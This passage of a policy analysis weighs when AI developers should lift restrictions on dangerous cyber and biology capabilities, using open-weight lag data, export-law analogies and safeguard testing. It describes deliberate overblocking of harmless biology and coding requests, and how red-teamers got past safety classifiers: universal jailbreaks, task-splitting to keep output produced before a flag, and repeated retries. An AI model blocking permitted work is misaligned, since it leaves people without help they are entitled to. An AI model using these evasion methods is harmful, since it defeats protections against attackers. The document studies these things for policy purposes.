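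Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricting access to China's Covid policy. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the policy ended. To keep the head start that restriction gives cyber defenders from ending the same way, they want a government-backed effort to choose which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can run, and send engineers to install them. An existing American programme, UPGRADE, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

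They also concede that a buffer delays useful products, makes the developer's claims harder for outsiders to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

This is the best-supported of the rival positions for cybersecurity. Just Security's article calls the approach uniquely suited to the field because a model that finds flaws can help to patch them almost as readily as to exploit them. That comparison is too optimistic for now, since Anthropic's partners found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them, but every repaired flaw is a lasting gain. Toner worries that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard. If so, her approach could fail badly, though a longer restriction would help only if it kept s down.

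### Keeping some biological abilities restricted

The case for permanent restriction is strongest where nobody can repair the target. Developers can patch a browser in days, but nobody can make people immune to a virus that doesn't exist yet. *From cyber-security to biosecurity* argues that one engineered virus might kill billions, leaving no chance to learn from mistakes, and that giving defenders the same AI may bring no "defender's dividend". A RAND report of August 2025 by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises, found that four of five broad asymmetries between attack and defence in biology favour the attacker.

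People who hold this view think that r is close to zero and H is enormous. Suppose H is 10,000, because even a small monthly chance of a pandemic weighs so heavily, while r is 0, s stays at 0.5, C is 20 and g is 0.8. Safeguards would then have to stop about 99.7 per cent of the remaining harm before release made sense. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want developers to open models only as far as they can demonstrate safety. They accept that some models may become too capable for any safe level of openness, in which case most of the world would never get them.

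Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives some reason to doubt that H is that large. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This is decent evidence that few trained biologists want to commit one, but weaker evidence about what people without the training would do if a model supplied it. Getting more data of this kind would mean people being harmed, which is why OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for an attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be.

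The claim that no repair is possible is too strong, because an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and get the laboratory work right. Governments can make each of these harder, for example by requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders. They can also stockpile protective equipment and detect outbreaks sooner. These measures raise r, though slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that attack has the advantage in biology, but *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes him as saying that future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

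In biology, the models that worry biosecurity experts also speed up the design of vaccines and antimicrobials, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that suppressing them indiscriminately weakens defences against biological threats. This is a good reason to restrict a few narrow abilities, such as help with evading DNA screening, rather than biology in general. A narrow restriction keeps C small while preserving most of the protection.

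The case for a permanent restriction is weakest on s. However large H is, a restriction prevents nothing once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, and many capable biological tools are already open, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Those tools are specialised, so they don't show that s is high for a general model's ability to coach a beginner through each step. But a permanent restriction depends on every developer capable of building such a model restricting it for ever. Supporters of a permanent restriction should therefore write down a reason that could fail, such as "no open model gives novices comparable help", even if they expect it to hold for decades.

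### Openness by default

Others think the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict access. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that regulators should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost, and should demand evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. This is a dispute about H, and a speculative estimate of H should count for less than a well-supported one, even if it is frightening.

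The commentary also puts C much higher than developers tend to. Keeping open models behind the frontier makes businesses and public agencies depend on a few companies. They must send those companies their data, and they can't inspect or adapt the systems they use. By August 2025, developers had shared about 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The commentary does accept restrictions on technology whose only plausible use is unlawful.

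Its claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages became hard to defend when Mythos Preview appeared about seven months later. Its argument about the burden of proof still holds, because a developer can now meet that burden for exploit writing by publishing test results, and should have to do the same for other abilities.

A second argument for openness is that restrictions don't work for long. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues warned in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that restriction delays the spread by a few months at most. They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity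 to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best evidence is the history of automated bug-finding. For years, programs such as fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have been better than humans at finding flaws on a large scale. These programs were free to everybody, including attackers, and became core tools of defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do.

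That history supports their view that r can rise without restriction, though they don't claim the change was painless. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. A head start might still have helped, and Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting advanced systems might be useful in the short run.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. On cybersecurity, they therefore disagree little with Toner. Both sides expect s to rise quickly and want r to rise faster, and they differ mainly over how much a few months' delay helps.

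The disagreement is sharper when nobody knows H. Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to show that a model is safe before opening it, while the AI Frontiers commentary would require regulators to show that a model is dangerous before closing it. Reversibility is a sensible way to choose between these rules. A developer can withdraw a hosted model if its guess about H proves wrong, so it can reasonably release one on weaker evidence than it would need to release downloadable weights.

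Kapoor and Narayanan also ask anyone who favours restrictions to say where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models or require approval for every release. They expect demands for restrictions to grow as models improve if no limits are stated. A developer that writes down which capability it is restricting, and what would make its reason for the restriction false, has given at least part of the answer.

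## Ending a restriction when others have the same capability

Scarcity no longer justifies a restriction once enough others have the capability. Someone has to decide whose models count and how closely they must match the restricted model. For Mythos Preview, reasonable answers to those questions give periods ranging from 23 days to about seven months.

### What "comparable" has to mean

The definition has to name the tasks, because finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different skills. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, whose weights it planned to publish. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, gave Z.ai's own scores. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can track down a flaw in real code and prove that it is there, GLM-5.3 got 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 got 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack,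 GLM-5.3 got 54.4 and Mythos 5 got 78.0. (Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, credits the rival scores to Fable 5, the public version.)

Supporters of lifting the restriction on Mythos could cite the first pair of scores and opponents the second, but the second pair is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Mythos Preview had already come close to the highest possible score on CyberGym, and a test on which every good model gets nearly full marks can't show which is better.

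Four other things belong in the definition:

- **Reliability.** How often does the model succeed in a given number of attempts?
- **Cost.** An attacker can run a cheap model many times, so a lower success rate may be enough.
- **Breadth.** A model that has learned to attack one browser engine hasn't matched one that can attack almost anything.
- **Availability.** The people whom the restriction is meant to exclude must be able to use the rival model for these tasks.

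A developer could write, for example, that an outside model is comparable if it completes at least 90 per cent as many of the listed tasks as the restricted model did, in the same number of attempts and at no more than twice the cost, on two unrelated sets of tasks, and if people can use it for those tasks without vetting. (The numbers are only there to show the form.)

The definition should also name the version of the model that others must match, and this should be the version that was restricted first. Between April and November, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If outsiders have to match the newest version, the restriction may never end, even after the capability that prompted it has become common. A newer model may deserve a restriction too, but its developer should have to argue for that separately.

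Another way to avoid a moving target is to define the condition by a task and a price, without reference to the restricted model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The previous section's hypothetical reason for restriction, that no unvetted model can do this sort of thing for under $500, would still have been true after that result. With a limit of $2,000, it would no longer have been true as of October.

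### Matches by other closed models

Much of the evidence on Mythos comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network of about 20 machines that a model attacks in a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

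OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same, also in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced the restriction, Willison (2026) noted that anyone could already use GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were less closely matched than they looked. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Epoch AI explains that the earlier comparisons used an internal version, while Anthropic's partners had received the stronger one. On Epoch's index of about fifteen cybersecurity tests, the partners' version was about 7 months ahead of the trend (with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was only 2 to 3 months ahead.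 An exit condition based on the April result would have compared GPT-5.5 with a model nobody outside Anthropic was using for real work.

By July the doubt mattered less, because another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done best on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. So within about four months at least one other company had closed the gap on that test.

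Attackers may not have been able to use the capability OpenAI had built. Government testers often switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure the most it can do, but the public gets the model with the safeguards on. In OpenAI's own demonstration, the standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a React exploit that the version for vetted defenders wrote.

An exit condition should weigh a rival's model by who can use it and for what. The model doesn't count if the rival also vets its users, but a rival matching the capability is still a useful sign that the head start is running out. If a rival offers a hosted model to everyone with safeguards, only what unvetted people can get out of it should count, including through jailbreaks that work reliably. An open-weight model counts in full, since its users can remove any training to refuse.

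Without this distinction, two careful developers could each cite the other's model, available only to vetted users, as proof that the capability was no longer scarce. Both would then release their models, even though no attacker previously had access to either.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag is the time between a restricted model reaching a capability and an unrestricted one matching it. AISI's first estimate of this lag for cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), compares open-weight models with the best closed ones.

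The testers used 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web attacks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

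On the cyber ranges the lag was longer. GLM-5.2 got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even at release. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. But the ranges are more relevant to an exit condition, because they are closer than short exercises to the capabilities people fear, which are why Mythos was restricted.

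A full run on a range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but this is worth doing only if DeepSeek sometimes succeeds.

The open models AISI tested had caught up with the frontier of February 2026. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open models would repeat the much larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The warning is relevant to any contract that would use "four to seven months" as a fixed term.

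Tests of the next open model suggested that the warning was justified. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by the 27th. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before that date. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) put the average for the top American models at 76.2 per cent. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, through an average of 20 of these flaws, while Kimi K3 did so through none.

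It did better on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the most capable closed models finished the attack six or seven times in ten. One success is weak evidence for any estimate of the success rate, but if the true rate is 10 per cent and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The range has no defenders and no penalty for noise, whereas failed attempts on a real network might set off alarms. A definition of "comparable" therefore needs to specify both the success rate and the test conditions.

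These results count against Uren (2026), who argued on 26 June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made the dispute about restriction irrelevant. A month later, the best of these models still could not fully take over the browser engine in any test.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August, but people disagreed about by how much. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeated an argument from a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview, and that little had visibly changed since its release. Epoch AI's figures don't support the claim that GLM-5.3 crossed that threshold. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The weights were due at the end of August, so that matches the frontier of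 roughly February, before Mythos Preview came out.

Lambert had also become less sure of the second half of the argument. So many critical flaws were disclosed in October that some people called it "Black October", and Lambert stood by most of the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, so it doesn't settle how much harm open models have done.

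Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, nevertheless found that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. It was the first open model to reach that level. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range, and AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

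The estimates for different models and measures vary a good deal.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber ranges (AISI) | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall capability (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
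| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges (AISI) | About 5 months, from 9 June to 4 November |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index (Raschka) | 64 days |

The overall figure for DeepSeek comes from CAISI (2026). The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index of general ability. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind when its weights came out, less than half its lag on the cyber ranges. General rankings are a poor guide to when a particular dangerous skill becomes common, but developers and critics will be tempted to use them because they are easy to find and frequently updated.

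### Working out the dates for Mythos

If Anthropic had tied its April restriction to AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from 7 April, the restriction would have ended between 7 August and 7 November 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | What had happened |
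|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 23 | GPT-5.5, open to the public with safeguards, had matched an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 August | 122 | Kimi K3 was the strongest open model in AISI's tests and remained far behind on exploits |
| End of August | about 145 | Weights of GLM-5.3 due: level on CyberGym, behind on exploits |
| 4 November | 211 | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro published |
| 2 December | 239 | Anthropic's forecast window opened |
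| 8 December | 245 | AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on its new ranges |

Ending the restriction on the earliest date in the range would have been too early, since no open model could do what Mythos did in August. The latest date would have been almost exactly right, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro three days before it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is a little stronger than Mythos Preview at hacking, so a model that matches Mythos 5 has probably matched Mythos Preview as well. The range is one good forecast, and it may have been partly luck, since Kimi K3.1 Pro could as easily have arrived in January.

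The first comparable models appeared earlier than Anthropic forecast. OpenAI had them months before the forecast window opened, and Moonshot had one about four weeks before. Whether this amounts to "many companies" depends on what Anthropic meant by "many", which is a good reason to put a number in an exit condition.

Official test results can also lag behind a model's release. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro from 4 November, but AISI's result came 34 days later. Until then, a restriction that could end only after an official test would have stayed in place, although attackers already had the model. A developer could shorten the delay by arranging in advance for a testing body to examine any leading open model within, say, two weeks of its release, and by having its own staff run the same tasks on the first day.

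### Foreign availability in export law

Governments have faced this problem with exports for decades. Part 768 of the American Export Administration Regulations sets out how the Commerce Department decides whether a product it controls for national security reasons has "foreign availability". This requires that buyers in the restricted country can actually get an equivalent of comparable quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

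Most of this carries over to AI models. The source must be foreign because American suppliers face the same control, so a second American product doesn't help the buyer whom the government wants to stop. For a restricted model, the equivalent is a source that people can use without being vetted by anyone. The phrase "in fact" is also useful because it rules out a rival's announcement and weights that a company has promised but not published.

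Anyone can copy published weights without limit, but running them takes hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the "3T" class, meaning about three trillion parameters, which is far too large for an ordinary computer. A well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware it needs, while a teenager may have to wait for a smaller model. An exit condition should therefore specify which attackers it concerns.

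A finding of foreign availability doesn't automatically end an export control. The President can keep the control on national security grounds while the government tries to persuade the other suppliers to stop. This makes some sense because the restriction can become useful again if the outside supply ends. Published model weights can't be withdrawn, so an override makes sense when the rival model is hosted but hardly any when its weights are public.

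People have made the same comparison for other restricted technologies. Opponents of American encryption controls surveyed foreign products to show that the controls were failing, and regulators of private imaging satellites consider what others already sell.

For computers, the American government instead set a speed limit above which sales to certain countries required a licence. Through the 1990s and 2000s, it kept raising the limit as ordinary machines caught up. Each increase removed the requirement for machines that had become common but kept it for the fastest ones. This is a reasonable way to restrict a technology that keeps improving, and Anthropic did something similar in September when it opened flaw-finding to everyone but kept exploit-writing restricted.

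But raising a limit doesn't end a restriction, and somebody has to keep raising it. A limit set at a fixed computer speed is out of date as soon as the next generation of chips arrives. Speed is also only a proxy for what officials worry about, and buyers could link several slower machines to do the work of a fast one. A restriction on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have the same faults. A limit defined by a task, such as writing a working browser exploit, stays relevant longer because attackers want the result itself, however the model acquired the skill.

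### When a less careful developer goes first

Some companies' safety policies let them change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

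These clauses allow a developer to loosen its rules but don't require it to. A developer could cite a rival's release when it wants to sell a model more widely, and ignore the same release when it prefers to keep the restriction. A sunset condition should therefore require the developer to either open access once a rival releases the same capability or publish a new reason for not doing so.

One objection to this condition is that it lets the least careful developer set the rule for everybody. If one company publishes dangerous weights, the careful companies drop their restrictions, and the next company cites those decisions as proof that the practice is normal. Developers might even start to look forward to a reckless release. This worry is serious because open models come with few working protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*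 reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that a safety group set it.

One argument for ending the restriction is that keeping it doesn't undo a rival's release, and from then on it mainly burdens defenders. The careful developer has better ways to express disapproval than withholding a tool that the rival's users already have.

The argument that a restriction is pointless once a rival has released the same capability applies only to what the rival has released. If an open model matches the restricted one at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, only the restriction on finding flaws should end. The argument also doesn't justify dropping all safeguards, because monitoring a hosted model still hinders the many attackers who can't run a huge model of their own. Nor does it justify the rival's release, since someone can consistently think that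 publishing the weights was wrong and that restricting an equivalent closed model is now pointless.

Governments are better placed than a competitor to deal with the careless developer. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the American government's voluntary safety reviews, which apparently leave out open-weight models, should cover them, and that the government should ban those that fail. Copies would still circulate, but most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Foreign sites and companies are harder to reach, and for those MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China. If such a ban worked, it would make the capability less available elsewhere, and a careful developer could justify keeping its restriction for longer.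 Until such a ban exists, an exit condition has to be based on what people can download.

Open developers may also take precautions before releasing a model. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai borrowed the language of Project Glasswing to explain the delay, so Anthropic's restriction had some influence on a competitor that was trying to make that restriction unnecessary. But two weeks is very little time to repair software, and after that anyone could remove the safeguards.

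## Ending a restriction when safeguards can replace it

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can end a general restriction even while the capability is rare, by opening the model to everybody and blocking only the dangerous requests. When Anthropic did this with Fable 5, Dianne Na Penn, one of its product heads, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was due to the company "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Outsiders can't check how confident a company feels, so an exit condition based on safeguards needs a test that the safeguards could fail.

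### How Fable 5's safeguards work

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company screens for cyberattacks in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Users see a notice when their request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

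Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class, including that of business customers, for 30 days and then deletes nearly all of it. The records help the company find attacks that show up only across many requests. It has promised not to train models on the records and to log every time a person looks at them.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. It aims to allow most low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems, and benign work, such as debugging. In practice, it also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some of the benign ones.

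Much of this overblocking is deliberate. A developer can choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. If the classifier blocks only requests that look clearly harmful, well-disguised attacks get through. Anthropic instead blocks any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, and calls the probably harmless requests this catches the "safety margin". The margin also absorbs small bypasses, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

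### What testers found before launch

Anthropic's main claim at launch was that outsiders in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws, had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attacks. The system card describes this and other tests in more detail.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
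| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5 per cent of tasks, against 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one method to the launch version | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |

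Nearly all of the 1,000 hours therefore went into attacking a different model. Bounty participants also couldn't automate attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Quartz (2026) reported a larger claim by Anthropic, that the American government, AISI and others had done thousands of hours of testing, but the system card doesn't account for that many.

AISI's result is the most worrying. Its testers got past Fable 5's safeguards for single questions within hours and were still making progress on longer attacks when Anthropic released the model. They cautioned that the time they took did not measure the safeguards' strength, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test. Still, Fable 5 held up better than some models already on the market. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI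 found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write an exploit (99.3 per cent) when nobody was trying to evade them. But the flag came after an average of 27 turns. Safeguards can flag nearly every whole task while flagging a much smaller share of individual requests, and an attacker who splits the work into small pieces may be able to keep what the model produced before the flag.

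### The classifier added in June

After Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers reported a way to get it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. A government order then took the model off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

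The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted these false positives to block an exploit demonstration that gave attackers very little help. It found that eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The change is hard to defend as a security measure, though it may have been worth making to get Fable 5 back to customers.

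Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement is encouraging because it had no product to sell. But Anthropic relayed the finding without a failure rate, and the finding doesn't show that the new classifier was needed, because CAISI also judged the old safeguards to be strong.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

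The argument over Amazon's report was partly about how serious the bypass was, and nobody had an agreed way to settle that. Anthropic then proposed a scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
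- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic can raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets a 4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials gets a 0.

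A jailbreak that adds no capability is always rated level 0, and how much it adds depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021 would have been serious, but every scanner now detects the flaw. This rule is useful for a sunset condition because the same bypass becomes less serious as the capability spreads. Under it, the bypass that Amazon reported would probably have scored 0.

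Discoverability is a weaker criterion. A technique scores 0 for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if the person who reported it keeps it secret. But someone else may find it a week later, which would mean the score was wrong from the start.

The scale is in use but unfinished. In late November Anthropic still called it an early draft on its page, and no final version seems to have appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, said the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The claim in June had been that there was no universal jailbreak. The newer wording could still be true if a universal jailbreak existed but was difficult to use and known to few people. An exit condition can borrow the four questions, but it would have to set out its own scoring rules.

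### Retries, and why "no jailbreak" can't be the test

A classifier that blocks 99 per cent of attempts gives excellent protection against somebody who tries once, but less against somebody who tries repeatedly. If a classifier blocks a share b of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − bⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of success if 99% are blocked | Chance of success if 99.9% are blocked |
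|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 69 | 50% | 7% |
| 230 | 90% | 21% |
| 459 | 99% | 37% |

A patient person could make 230 attempts in a day, and a program could make them in minutes. Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating the same blocked prompt may fail every time, which helps the developer, but attackers learn from each failure.

The developer can limit retries by suspending accounts. If it closes an account after three blocked attempts, an attacker facing a 99 per cent block rate has about a 3 per cent chance of getting a request through per account, and needs 77 accounts for a 90 per cent chance. That is a real obstacle if each account requires proof of identity. But if the classifier also blocks one in every hundred harmless requests, an honest customer would lose the account after about 300 requests on average, which a busy programmer can send in a few days.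 False alarms therefore weaken security as well as annoying people, because the developer can't treat a block as evidence of bad intent.

A condition of "no jailbreak" has a different fault, which is that no amount of testing can show it has been met. After 2,000 failed submissions in the private bounty, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, if submissions were independent). At that rate, another 2,000 submissions would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one jailbreak.

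The condition also gives developers a reason to test less. Suppose experts find a universal jailbreak once in every 1,000 hours of work on average. A developer that pays for 100 hours of testing will find nothing, and so pass, about 90 per cent of the time. A developer with identical safeguards that pays for 5,000 hours will pass less than 1 per cent of the time.

How much expert work a jailbreak takes is a better measure of safeguards than whether one exists. Anthropic says that full robustness is "probably impossible". Computer Weekly reported that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold for several days against top experts, which can be tested.

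### False alarms and the biology safeguards

Anthropic's figure that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions doesn't measure how often they blocked harmless work. If 4 per cent of sessions involved biology or security, and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the figure would still be below 5 per cent even though no one in those fields could use the model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed it for everyone by weeks or months. At launch, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the biology and security filters as apparently "quite sensitive" and said they could be frustrating. After the model returned in July, users complained that it refused basic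 biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on 7 August, after rewriting the rules that define what to block, describing harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining the classifier on new examples. People could now get help from Fable 5 with interpreting laboratory results or understanding symptoms, but not with virology, toxicology or molecular design. Deciding what to block is hard in biology because harmless research can involve dangerous material. Developing a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against.

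The resulting fall of about 85 per cent in biology blocks could mean that the classifier had become better at telling requests apart, or that it had become more lenient. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it did not report how often the old and new versions missed such research, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change was an improvement.

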